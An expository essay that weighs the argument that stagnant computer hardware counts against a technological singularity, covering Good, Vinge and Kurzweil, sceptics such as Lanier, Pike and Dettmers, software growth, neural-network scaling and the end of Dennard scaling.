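# Hardware Stagnation, Software Progress and the Case Against a Technological Singularity

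## The singularity and the argument from stagnant computers

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven technological growth becomes so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. The best-known route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, and those machines design better ones still. People who expect a singularity have often cited the enormous growth in computer speed and memory since the 1940s. Some sceptics argue that computers have become faster and more numerous since the 1980s but are still the same kind of thing, and that this history gives no reason to expect a machine to start a runaway growth in intelligence. Critics of this argument reply that software has diversified and improved a great deal, so slow change in hardware is weak evidence against a singularity.

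Much of the dispute depends on a few ordinary terms. Hardware is the physical machine, including its chips, memory and cables. Software is the set of instructions the machine carries out, and an algorithm is the method those instructions follow. Compute is the number of elementary operations, such as additions, that a calculation uses or a machine can supply. Scale is the amount of something already present, such as speed, memory or machines, as opposed to its design. For example, a computer looking for one name in an alphabetical list of a million may take a million steps if it reads from the top. If it opens the list in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the name and repeats, it takes about twenty. Switching to the second method is a change of design, while buying a faster computer to run the first is a change of scale.

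An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold gain is three orders of magnitude. In discussions of self-improving machines, a generation is one completed round in which a system produces a better successor, not a manufacturer's yearly release of new models.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. He gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence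 explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

Those steps do not include a trend in hardware. Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by about 1980, but he used the figure to guess how the first ultraintelligent machine would have to work, and his argument for the explosion does not depend on it. His word "unquestionably" is easier to challenge, because a machine could be able to design a better one without it being clear how much better the new machine would be, how long the work would take, or how many times the process could repeat.

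In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, defined the singularity by the limits of foresight, as a point "where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected greater-than-human intelligence to cause it by greatly speeding up progress and creating still more intelligent entities on a shorter timescale. Without such intelligence, he thought, people would get only a glut of technical riches. He listed four ways it might arise: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware. Because hardware had improved steadily for decades, Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

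The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his argument on the historical growth of computing power. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. By his reckoning, this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil counted such chips as the fifth technology to continue the trend, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another technology to take over. He counted slightly more than 32 doublings in performance since the first programmable computers. Thirty-two doublings multiply performance by about 4.3 billion, which is between nine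 and ten orders of magnitude.

Steady doubling does not produce a singularity in the mathematical sense. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that a mathematical singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. A quantity that doubles at a steady rate is still finite at every date. To reach infinity in a finite time, the doublings must keep getting shorter. If one takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years. Good's loop could behave like this for a while, provided that each machine finishes its redesign sooner than the last. Kurzweil says explicitly that his growth rates stay finite and that the change would only look like a break to observers with today's minds. He also thinks people can say sensible things about life after the singularity, which Vinge largely denies.

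These differences determine what counts as evidence. A lasting halt in hardware progress would invalidate Kurzweil's extrapolation and throw off Vinge's dates. It would weaken Good's argument much less, since a sufficiently able machine might improve its successors through software alone. Conversely, chips could keep getting faster for decades without any machine becoming good at designing machines, in which case Good's explosion would never start. Loose use of the term "singularity" obscures these differences. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, he described one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is close to Kurzweil's sense and quite different from Good's.

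### The argument in four premises

The sceptical case is spread across talks, magazine essays, blog posts and online threads, and no single paper contains all of it. The best-known academic critiques, by the philosopher David Thorstad and the computer scientist Toby Walsh, are more about diminishing returns and limits than about stagnant computers. Pieced together, the sceptical case runs as follows.

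1. Computer systems have changed little since the 1980s except in scale.
2. More scale does not bring the change in kind that a singularity needs.
3. Software has not supplied that change and will not.
4. Physical and mathematical limits would stall self-improving machines after a few generations.
5. Therefore, people should not expect a singularity.

In January 2009 Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, started a long debate about something close to premise 1 when he asked the programmers' forum Stack Overflow for *Significant new inventions in computing since 1980* (2009). He received 129 answers, including the World Wide Web, the file-sharing system BitTorrent and Google's method of running one job across thousands of unreliable machines. When someone suggested desktop publishing and colour screens, Kay replied that the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto had high-quality printing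 and colour in the 1970s. He
answered a suggestion of tagging by citing Douglas Engelbart's work of 1962 to 1972. One contributor objected that most inventions recombine existing pieces, and premise 1 does depend largely on whether a recombination counts as new. Kay wanted programmers to have better ideas and drew no conclusion about the singularity.

Other writers extend the complaint to technology in general. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer. He thought he had seen less change. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson, in *The Singularity*, saw the iPod as already present in the Victrola, an early record player. Such comparisons depend heavily on which inventions the writer picks, and even a fair list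 would show only that everyday life has changed slowly, which is weak evidence about a machine whose main effect would be on research.

The second premise is more interesting, partly because Vinge accepted a version of it. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living." He called mere fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and reserved strong superhumanity for minds of a different design. But he added that a dog's mind might produce something different if it were cleverly rewired and then run fast.

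The blog post *The Fallacy of the "Singularity"* goes further and argues that, if "smarter" means able to solve more problems, computers are no smarter than in the 1930s. Undecidable problems (those that no algorithm can settle in every case) remain undecidable, and faster machines only shorten the wait for the rest. This standard is too strict to be useful. It ranks a method that needs a billion years equally with one that needs a second, and no improvement in software could make a computer smarter by it either. A better form of premise 2 would concern programs that learn from data. Their abilities can change with more training, without anyone rewriting the program, and whether those changes ever amount to a change in kind is a question for experiment.

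Premise 3 makes a claim about the past and a prediction, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) argued for both in *One Half a Manifesto*. He pointed out that someone has to write the software that starts the chain of self-designing computers, and that "humans have given absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software". He also disputed the belief that Moore's law speeds up gains in the quality of information systems as well as their quantity. This was a fair description of computing in 2000, but the prediction needs a reason to expect the future to resemble 2000. Lanier's reason was that real computers, unlike the ideal ones of theory, break in ways people cannot always analyse and are hard to improve because old software locks people in. That explains why progress is slow and annoying, but it does not obviously explain why nobody could ever write the program.

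Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher known for getting large models to run on modest hardware, argues for premise 4 in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He begins with the physical nature of computation: a chip has to move information to the place where it does the arithmetic, and the resources this takes grow quickly with distance. He then claims that in every field linear progress needs exponential resources. If each equal step forward takes twice the resources of the one before, ten steps together take 1,023 times as much as the first. He concludes that a superintelligence would face the same constraint, and so would fill gaps in capability without advancing the frontier. This argument does not require computers to have stagnated since the 1980s. Dettmers grants that larger scale has improved AI, but he says that the means of scaling further are running out.

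Premise 4 can therefore stand alone. Someone could believe that the Web, modern programming languages and machine learning were all profound novelties and still expect self-improvement to stall. The thread *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* began with a post that argued for such a stall from limits such as a maximum of 10²² operations for one euro. Such limits matter only if they are close to what machines can already do. A commenter doubted that the figure was a physical limit. The commenter's stronger reply was that even the post's most pessimistic assumption would not rule out a singularity, because an intelligence with an IQ of 200 needs at most three megawatt-hours to train, roughly what a human brain consumes by adulthood.

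Refuting premises 1 to 3 also would not establish that a singularity will happen. It would show that computing changes in kind, and perhaps that software will go on changing it. This would remove a reason for doubt but would not answer Good's open questions. The web browser, for example, was a new kind of software, but no browser has designed a better one. To establish a singularity, one would have to show that machines can improve their successors, that each gain is large and quick enough to feed the next, and that the process goes on long enough to outrun human control.

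### Two opposite complaints about stagnation

People who say that computing has stagnated may mean opposite things. The older complaint is that hardware improves quickly but software does not. Rob Pike made this complaint about operating systems in his talk *Systems Software Research is Irrelevant* (2000), and Lanier's essay of the same year makes a similar one. On this view, the singularity won't happen because nobody knows how to use the extra speed.

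Dettmers makes a newer and nearly opposite complaint. He says the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run most AI models reached their best performance per unit of cost around 2018, and that later gains came from one-off features such as arithmetic on shorter numbers. He thinks software is still improving and that a small company with better methods might build the best model and make its rivals' expensive hardware a liability. Dan Fu of the computing company Together AI disputes the pessimism about hardware. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he estimated that leading training runs use about 20 per cent of a chip's arithmetic capacity, and that finished models often use less than 10 per cent when answering users. Full use would make training up to five times as fast on the same chips. That would be a useful gain, but it would happen only once and would not restore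 a trend of endless doubling.

The confusion matters because evidence against one complaint may not count against the other. Proof that chips are still improving counts against Dettmers but not against Pike's complaint. Proof that algorithms have improved enormously counts against Lanier, though Dettmers could accept much of it. A sceptic also cannot make both complaints about the same years, since premise 1 presupposes that scale kept growing. Saying that computers since the 1980s have changed only in speed contradicts saying that their speed has not changed, but a sceptic can consistently say that scale grew until about 2018 and then stopped growing.

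"Hardware has stopped changing" can mean either that today's processors follow the same basic design as those of the 1980s or that their performance has levelled off. Only the second would stop compute from getting cheaper for AI developers.

### What the sceptic may be concluding

"There will be no singularity" can also mean several different things. Bisson seems to believe that no machine will exceed human ability, because computers only store and calculate for people and can tell them nothing they have not put in. If that is right, the first machine that Good's argument requires will never exist. Bisson's conclusion rests on premises 2 and 3, and a single machine that outperformed people across intellectual work would refute it, whether or not an intelligence explosion followed.

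A more moderate sceptic denies only runaway self-improvement. Machines might surpass people at many tasks and help to design their successors, with each round bringing a modest gain and requiring more resources than the last. Dettmers likewise argues that self-improvement yields incremental gains. He also denies that AI will reach human level, but he includes physical labour in his definition and gives separate, economic reasons. He does not have a low opinion of current systems. In January 2026, a month after his essay on limits, he advised readers that AI agents should write more than 90 per cent of code and text.

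Growth may also take off and soon end. In 1993 Vinge described a similar case, in which hardware performance begins to level off in the early 2000s because nobody manages to automate the design work needed for further improvement. People would have some very powerful machines but no way to improve them further. He thought this would look like a golden age, and also like an end of progress. In his version the halt comes before any machine wakes up. Premise 4 puts it after self-improvement has begun, so the number of generations before the halt matters. If each generation doubles performance, a stall after three leaves machines eight times as capable as at the start, and a stall after ten leaves them about a thousand times as capable. In the second case growth would have ended, as the sceptic predicted, but it might already have escaped human control.

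## What has changed in computers since the 1980s besides scale

Premise 1, that computer systems have changed little since the 1980s except in scale, is more plausible than people who grew up with smartphones might expect. Nearly all computers still follow the stored-program design of the 1940s, in which a processor fetches and carries out instructions held in the same memory as the data. Bell Labs began developing the Unix operating system in 1969, and its close relatives run most of today's servers and phones. Unix's main programming language, C, dates from the early 1970s, as does the first design of TCP/IP, the rules computers use to send data across the internet.

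### The case for continuity

In the 2016 blog post *The Singularity Will Be Built Out of the Same Old Stuff*, a chip designer with more than thirty years' experience examined the computer layer by layer. The designer's first processor, from the early 1980s, had 110,000 transistors and ran at 5 MHz. A recent one had 130 million transistors and ran at 750 MHz, which is about 1,200 times as many transistors and 150 times the clock speed (the post gives 250, apparently a slip). The designer put the overall gain at about 2,000 times the speed for a twentieth of the price.

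The underlying components of computers have hardly changed. Chips are still made of silicon, and the basic transistor is a type from the 1960s. The standard circuits for logic and memory come from the 1970s, and the ways of representing numbers come from the late 1940s. Modern processors overlap instructions, predict which way a program will branch and keep recent data in fast memory. Supercomputers already did all this by the 1970s, but now thirty-dollar devices do it too.

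Rob Pike made a similar comparison in 2000, between a high-end workstation of that year and one of 1990.

| | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 33 MHz MIPS R3000 | 600 MHz Alpha or Pentium III |
| Memory | 32 megabytes | 512 megabytes |
| Network | 10 megabits a second | 100 megabits a second |
| Software | Unix, X Windows, Emacs, TCP/IP | the same, plus the web browser Netscape |
| Languages | C, C++ | the same, plus Java and a little Perl |

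He concluded that "Hardware has changed dramatically; software is stagnant." Yet the hardware gains in his table are all increases in quantity, with 18 times the clock speed, 16 times the memory and 10 times the network speed. A defender of premise 1 can therefore use the table, since it shows bigger machines running much the same programs.

Trammell Hudson, who used to write operating systems for supercomputers, extended the table by fourteen years in *Utah2014* (2014) and concluded that the longer record "supports his point even more strongly". In *Systems Software Research is Irrelevant, by Rob Pike*, Arto shared the update with a forum of hobbyist operating system developers, but one of them asked why a stable base of software and protocols should be a bad thing. The question is fair, since keeping the same foundation doesn't mean a technology has failed, as railways show by still using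 two rails.

Pike's table has "Unix" in both columns, but a system can change a great deal internally while its name and commands stay the same. A developer of Solaris, a commercial Unix, made this point in the 2004 blog post *Whither systems research?*. The developer agreed with most of Pike's conclusions but thought he had focused too much on the surface of the system and too little on its internals, where a new file system or debugger can be as original as a new language.

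Pike's explanation for the stagnation was mostly social. Personal computers had become so cheap and good that few people still worked on other designs. New systems had to support a long list of existing standards, and he estimated that this accounted, directly or indirectly, for 90 to 95 per cent of the work on Plan 9, the system Bell Labs built after Unix. A realistic system also took more person-years than most university departments could supply. He thought there were still plenty of possibilities and listed several things worth building. Like the lock-in that Lanier blamed, these obstacles slow people down but need not stop a program that could write an operating system in a week.

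Lanier was gloomier. He thought software was getting slower and more bloated as fast as processors improved, and he called the failure to write much better software the "Great Shame" of computer science. Around 1990 his laptop took about an hour to index its files for searching, while his much faster laptop of 2000 had to run all night. He gave several reasons: many algorithms need more than twice the time for twice the data, disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of disk connections, and large programs fill up with old code that programmers are afraid to change. The laptop comparison somewhat overstates the problem, since the newer machine presumably held far more files.

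Some of Lanier's colleagues imagined that a neural network running on Linux might grow until it had a moment of insight and rewrote its own operating system. Lanier replied that software comes in layers, and that in every example he knew, a layer that can change fast cannot change very much. He compared this to germs, which adapt quickly to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

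### New kinds of software and hardware

The argument that computers have changed starts with how people use them. Nobody in 1985 could click on a word and get a page from another continent. Tim Berners-Lee built the web around 1990 at the physics laboratory CERN, and it appears in Pike's table as one added word, "Netscape". Search engines came next, and Google's early one used a new method as well as a bigger index. It scored each page by the scores of the pages that linked to it, and repeated the calculation until the scores stabilized. This method could not have been used before the web because it relied on links between pages.

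Phones combined a computer, a camera, a satellite receiver and a permanent network connection in one pocket-sized device, which made live maps and ride-hailing possible. Machine learning changed how programmers get a computer to do something. They give it examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers fit them. The idea is older than the 1980s, but hardly anyone outside a laboratory relied on it then.

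Hardware has also become more varied. A graphics processor has thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. Engineers designed it to draw pictures, but it also suits neural networks, which consist mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Google's first tensor processor, a chip for running neural networks, has a grid of 65,536 units, each of which multiplies two numbers, adds the result to a running total and passes it to its neighbour without returning it to memory. The chip designer wrote in 2016 that massive parallelism of the kind graphics processors use and "dataflow" designs, which closely resemble the tensor processor's grid, "never made it". Google announced its chip that same year. Computer scientists had described such grids in the late 1970s, but they remained a speciality for decades and now do much of the world's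 AI computing.

Kinds of software are hard to count, but the volunteer project Debian offers a rough measure. Debian assembles free programs around the Linux operating system and distributes them in packages, the units that a user installs. The package counts up to 2023 come from Debian's history of its releases, and the last comes from its announcement of version 13 (Debian, 2025).

| Release | Date | Packages |
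|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | June 1996 | 474 |
| 2.2 | August 2000 | over 3,900 |
| 3.1 | June 2005 | about 15,400 |
| 4.0 | April 2007 | about 18,000 |
| 11 | August 2021 | 59,551 |
| 12 | June 2023 | 64,419 |
| 13 | August 2025 | 69,830 |

The number of packages grew about 147-fold in 29 years. Up to 2007 it doubled roughly every two years, about as fast as Moore's law, but since then it has taken more than nine years to double. The count also overstates variety, since many packages do the same job, as the web browsers Firefox and Konqueror do.

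How the packages depend on one another is more informative than how many there are. In *Evolution of a Modular Software Network*, Fortuna, Bonachela and Levin (2011) mapped the dependencies among packages in ten Debian releases and looked for modules, which are groups of packages that depend mainly on one another. Most new packages joined a few large modules that had formed in the earliest releases. The number of modules with at least 5 per cent of all packages stayed at about seven while the collection grew from 448 packages to 28,245.

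*Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* (Villegas, Muñoz and Bonachela, 2020) covers the same network through fourteen releases to 2019. In the first releases, about 80 per cent of packages were not used by any other package. That share fell steadily as developers built on one another's work, and the average number of other packages each one needed rose from 1.5 to almost five.

So the new software grew on top of the old. In 2002, according to *Measuring Woody*, 63 per cent of the code in Debian was in C, and the 2025 release still includes Emacs, Perl and a C library. The core shows continuity, while the change is in the tens of thousands of packages around it. This kind of growth also causes problems that Lanier would recognise. When Fortuna and colleagues simulated a user installing packages at random, the share that could be installed fell from 96 per cent in the early releases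 to 71 per cent, because more and more packages conflicted with one another.

### Whether variety brings machines closer to intelligence

The existence of seventy thousand software packages might have nothing to do with intelligence. Scaruffi (2018) points out in *Intelligence is not Artificial* that change is different from progress. Randomly altering every cell in your body would be a rapid and dramatic change, but not an improvement. Lanier sides with the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who argued that evolution tends towards variety and that people only imagine it was heading towards them. By analogy, software may spread into every available niche, from payroll to entertainment, without getting any closer to a machine that designs machines.

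This is right as a warning against reading a direction into the Debian figures, since writing more text editors, however many, will not produce a mind. But Gould's picture gives sceptics about the singularity little support, because blind diversification did eventually produce human intelligence. That took a few billion years, whereas software developers work deliberately, copying what works within weeks and investing heavily in the branches that look promising. Variety can also supply parts for later inventions. Graphics processors exist because people wanted better-looking games, and AI researchers then found a use for them that their designers hadn't planned.

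A better argument for slow progress concerns the work of writing software. In *No Silver Bullet*, Fred Brooks (1986) distinguished the accidental difficulties of programming, which come from tools such as clumsy languages and slow machines, from the essential difficulty of working out a large and exact structure of interlocking ideas. Better tools remove only the accidental part. If that part takes up a fraction *a* of the effort, eliminating it multiplies a programmer's output by 1/(1 − *a*). Output doubles if half the effort is accidental, and a tenfold gain requires nine-tenths. Brooks doubted that the accidental share was still that high, and he predicted that no single development would make programming ten times more productive within a decade.

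He gave four reasons why the essential part stays hard:

- **Complexity.** Programmers merge any two parts of a program that are alike, so a larger program has more different parts, where a larger building mostly has more of the same ones.
- **Conformity.** Software has to fit tax rules, old file formats and other arbitrary things that no theory will ever simplify.
- **Changeability.** Users keep finding new purposes for a successful program and asking for more, and it usually outlives the machine it was written for.
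- **Invisibility.** A program has no shape in space, so there is no equivalent of a floor plan to help people think about it.

Brooks also thought that software looked stagnant because people compared it with hardware, and that this was the wrong standard. Hardware had improved by six orders of magnitude in price and performance in thirty years, which he believed no other technology had done since civilisation began. He expected steady work on software to bring a tenfold gain eventually, so his view supports slow progress better than it supports no progress. The slow progress he described was in how fast people write programs, and a program that takes a team five years to finish may still do something that no earlier program did.

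The most dated part of Brooks's essay is its discussion of AI. He expected little help from AI because the hard part of programming is "deciding what to say, not saying it". He observed that speech recognition and image recognition used methods with little in common, and he struggled to see how image recognition could make any real difference to programmers. Today one neural network design handles speech, images and program code, and programmers give it whole tasks, including some of the deciding. Brooks's formula is still correct, but its limit applies only to tools that leave the essential part of programming to a person.

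### Three meanings of "changed"

The answer depends on whether Premise 1 is about what computers can compute in principle, how people design them, or what people can use them for.

In 1936, Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a table of rules. He showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can do the work of any other if someone writes the other machine's table on its tape. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with a limited tape, so a computer from 1985 can run anything that a computer from 2026 can, given enough time and memory. Even quantum computers can solve only the problems that an ordinary computer can, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, though the simulation may take impractically long.

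In this sense premise 1 is true but trivial, because no invention could ever count as a change. Scaruffi relies on this sense when he writes that the intelligence of machines is still what Turing gave them and that only miniaturisation has accelerated. Elsewhere in the same chapter he says that progress in algorithms is what really matters for AI. That is a much better standard, and universality has no bearing on it. Universality may even help the sceptic's opponents, because if thinking is a kind of computation, a machine from 1985 could already think in principle. The sceptic then needs some other reason why no machine ever will.

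Premise 1 is partly true as a claim about design. Computers still use stored programs, silicon transistors and C. But graphics and tensor processors, the web and the practice of training programs on examples are real changes, or at least old, once marginal ideas that have become central. A singularity does not obviously need a replacement for the stored program. That design keeps programs in memory as data, so one program can read and rewrite another, as a self-improving machine would have to do.

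Premise 1 is false as a claim about use. In *Fifty Years of Programming and Moore's Law*, John Walker (2017) describes a test program for scientific calculation that he ran on every new machine he could get. In 1984 it took 3,290 seconds on an IBM personal computer. In 2017 it took the equivalent of 0.00027 seconds on a server with 64 processor cores, about twelve million times faster. Some of that gain came from software, since the 1984 figure is for a slow version of the language BASIC and the same test in C took 2,132 seconds. Walker, a founder of Autodesk, built the company on this trend. He looked for programs that would be useful if computers were faster, started writing them, and counted on the hardware to catch up. The drafting program AutoCAD went on sale in 1982 but did not reach its potential until faster machines arrived in 1984.

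A computer may be able to run a program in principle but be far too slow to run it in practice. Leading developers have used 10²⁶ operations to train a large AI model. The Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of 1985, could do at most about 1.9 billion operations a second, so the same training would have taken it at least about 1.7 billion years.

- 10²⁶ ÷ (1.9 × 10⁹ per second) ≈ 5.3 × 10¹⁶ seconds
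- 5.3 × 10¹⁶ seconds ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷ seconds per year) ≈ 1.7 billion years

Turing's theorem implies that computers in 1985 could have done the calculation in principle, but nobody could have carried it out in practice. Finishing in a hundred days would have taken about six billion Cray-2s working together perfectly, more than one for every person then alive. Each Cray-2 also had only about two billion bytes of memory, a thousandth of what a model with a trillion adjustable numbers takes up at two bytes each.

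### Neural networks as a test of scale

Premise 2 is that more scale does not bring the change in kind that a singularity needs. Neural networks are the best test of this premise because their central method is backpropagation, a training procedure that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made popular in 1986. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Backpropagation works backwards from each error to find how much each weight contributed to it, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

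If computers have changed only in scale since the 1980s, today's AI must be the result of scale. Much of the evidence points that way. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Deep Neural Nets*, found that 33 years later their paper "reads remarkably modern". Its age shows in its size, as it used only 7,291 small grey images and about 1,000 artificial neurons. Karpathy rebuilt the network and updated it with modern methods, which cut its errors by 60 per cent, according to *深度神经网络*, a Chinese digest of his post. Over the same 33 years, data sets and models grew about 100 million times. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, likewise writes that progress in the field has depended greatly on the hardware and software available.

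The 60 per cent probably understates the contribution of better methods. Reading digits is an easy problem, and many later inventions made much larger networks trainable, so they do little for a network of 1,000 neurons. Until about 2015, making a network deeper often made it worse. Researchers at Microsoft found that a plain network with 56 layers made more mistakes than one with 20, even on the images it had trained on. Extra layers helped only after the researchers changed the design, adding shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. They could then train networks with more than a hundred layers.

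The transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017, is the best-known example of progress that did not come from scale alone. Most earlier language networks were recurrent. They read one word at a time and updated a running summary, so a thousand-word text took a thousand sequential steps, and the early words tended to fade from the summary. A transformer compares the words with one another directly. For each word it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one word with the key of another, entry by entry, and adds up the products to score how relevant the second word is to the first. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to average the values. A thousand words require about a million comparisons, but during training these do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units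 can do many of them at once.

The transformer was a real change of design, and large transformers get better results than recurrent networks from the same compute. But this advantage depends on scale. A 1986 machine that did a few operations at a time would have gained very little from a design that allows a million comparisons in parallel. The ingredients (multiplication, weighted averages and backpropagation) were all available in 1986, so someone with Kay's standards could call the transformer one more recombination. Nobody knows whether a recurrent network would have caught up if someone had spent 10²⁶ operations on it.

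The sceptic's argument has a problem whether or not the transformer and similar inventions were essential. If they were, computers have changed in more than scale and premise 1 is false. If they were only a convenience, then scale turned programs that read postcodes into programs that hold conversations and write software, which casts doubt on premise 2. A sceptic could still keep both premises by denying that this is a change in kind. Scaruffi used to ask believers in accelerating machine intelligence what machines could do that they could not do five years earlier, and he heard only of small refinements. That was a good question in 2018, but it is now easy to answer.

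The closest thing to a clean experiment on scale is GPT-3, a transformer that OpenAI trained in several sizes in 2020, with nearly the same design and the same amount of text for each. None of the versions was programmed to add. The one with 13 billion weights got about half of two-digit additions right and fewer than 10 per cent of three-digit ones. The one with 175 billion got almost all the two-digit additions right and about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones.

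In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford objected that such jumps often come from the way researchers score the answers. A model that gets each digit of a three-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right one time in eight. At 93 per cent per digit, it gets 80 per cent of whole answers right. The model's skill may therefore have grown smoothly even though the score, which counts only fully correct answers, rose sharply.

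That is a good reason not to expect abilities to appear suddenly at some particular size. It does less to defend premise 2, because many uses are all-or-nothing too. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a drafting program that takes an hour to redraw the screen has little practical use. Smooth growth in one quantity can take a machine past a threshold that matters a great deal to its users, and it is reasonable to call that a "change in kind".

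Training also counters two of the older arguments. Vinge's dog gains nothing from a thousand years of fast thinking because its brain keeps the same wiring. In a neural network, the weights are the wiring and training changes them, so scaling up training is closer to rewiring the dog than to speeding it up. Lanier's rule about layers also fails here, because the weights change both quickly and substantially. The training code can stay almost the same for months, and the Linux underneath it for years, while the weights change millions of times and the network learns to translate Polish or play chess. It learns these skills without having a moment of insight and rewriting Linux.

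A singularity would need a machine that can carry out the long chain of steps involved in designing a better one, and small differences in reliability at each step greatly affect its chance of finishing. A machine that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it will succeed 90 per cent of the time. If larger models keep making fewer mistakes per step, scale alone could turn a machine that usually fails at such a project into one that usually completes it. These figures hold only if the mistakes are independent and the machine cannot go back and correct them. More training would also have to improve every step, since one step that it could not improve would be enough to break the chain.

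## Whether hardware performance is still improving

Larger neural networks need more compute, so scaling can keep producing new abilities only while developers can afford more compute. Whether hardware is still improving depends on which quantity you measure. Clock speed has barely risen in twenty years, while the amount of arithmetic a dollar buys on an AI chip keeps growing quickly.

### Clock speed and Dennard scaling

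A processor's clock sets how fast it works through its steps. In the early 1980s a typical processor ran at about 5 MHz, or five million ticks a second. Intel's Pentium 4 passed 3 GHz in late 2002, 600 times as fast. Another twenty years of growth at that rate would have taken clocks to about 1,800 GHz. Instead, Intel cancelled its 4 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004, and most processors have run at around 3 GHz since, though the fastest desktop chips now reach about 6 GHz in short bursts.

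Clock speeds rose for so long because of Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. A transistor that switches *f* times a second uses power in proportion to *C* × *V*² × *f*, where *V* is the voltage and *C*, the capacitance, is the amount of charge it takes per volt. Suppose engineers shrink the voltage and every dimension of the chip by a factor of *k*:

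- *C* falls by *k* and *V*² falls by *k*², while the shorter distances let *f* rise by *k*. Each transistor therefore uses *k*² times less power.
- The same area holds *k*² times as many transistors.
- The heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

With *k* at about 1.4, each new generation of chips had twice as many transistors, ran 40 per cent faster and got no hotter.

By the mid-2000s, chipmakers could no longer keep lowering the voltage as they shrank transistors. A transistor leaks some current even when it is switched off, and it leaks more if it is designed to switch at a lower voltage. Each reduction of a tenth of a volt raises the leakage roughly tenfold, so chipmakers stopped at a supply of about one volt. If they had kept raising clock speeds at that voltage, each generation would have given off twice as much heat per square millimetre as the last. Even at a fixed clock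 speed, this heat rises by about 40 per cent a generation, so designers often have to leave parts of a chip idle.

### More operations per tick

Designers used the extra transistors to do more things at once. In the ideal case, slowing a processor core by 20 per cent lets it run at 20 per cent lower voltage, which cuts its power use to 0.8³, or about half, of the original. Two such cores do 1.6 times the work of the original core for about the same power, provided the program can use both.

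Many programs cannot make full use of more processor cores, because only part of their work can run in parallel. If that part is a fraction *a* of the total, even an unlimited number of cores can speed up the program by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *a*). A program that is 90 per cent parallel therefore gets at most ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about parallel computers. Neural networks suit parallel chips unusually well, because most of the multiplications within a layer do not depend on one another's results.

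Specialised units save energy as well as time. In 2014, Mark Horowitz of Stanford University published rough estimates of the energy used by chips from a few years earlier. An ordinary instruction took about 70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly for fetching it and organising the work, while multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 4. A unit that does many multiplications per instruction uses less energy on each, because they share that overhead. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, introduced tensor cores in 2017, each of which did 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle.

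The other big gain came from shorter numbers. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes sixteen single-digit multiplications, but multiplying two two-digit numbers takes only four, and the circuits that multiply numbers shrink in much the same way. Shorter numbers also take up less memory. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview updated in November 2026, gives a rough rule that halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors surprisingly well, so developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. They can't go much further, since a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values and a 1-bit number has two.

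### Density, cost and energy

Transistors are still shrinking, though more slowly than Moore's law predicts. Nvidia's P100 chip of 2016 had about 25 million transistors per square millimetre and its H100 of 2022 had about 98 million, a doubling every three years. Nvidia fitted 208 billion transistors into its B200 in 2024 by joining two large pieces of silicon in one package. Some parts of a chip are also shrinking more than others. When TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, moved from its 5-nanometre process to its 3-nanometre process, logic circuits became about 1.6 times as dense, but on-chip memory cells stayed almost the same size.

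The sceptics' strongest evidence is the cost per transistor. Each new process needs more expensive machines and more manufacturing steps, which can cancel the benefit of fitting more transistors on a wafer. Milind Shah of Google told a conference in 2023 that the cost had been flat since the 28-nanometre process of about 2012. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated in 2020 that it had kept falling until the 7-nanometre process of 2018. On either account, the steady fall that accompanied Moore's law for decades seems to be over.

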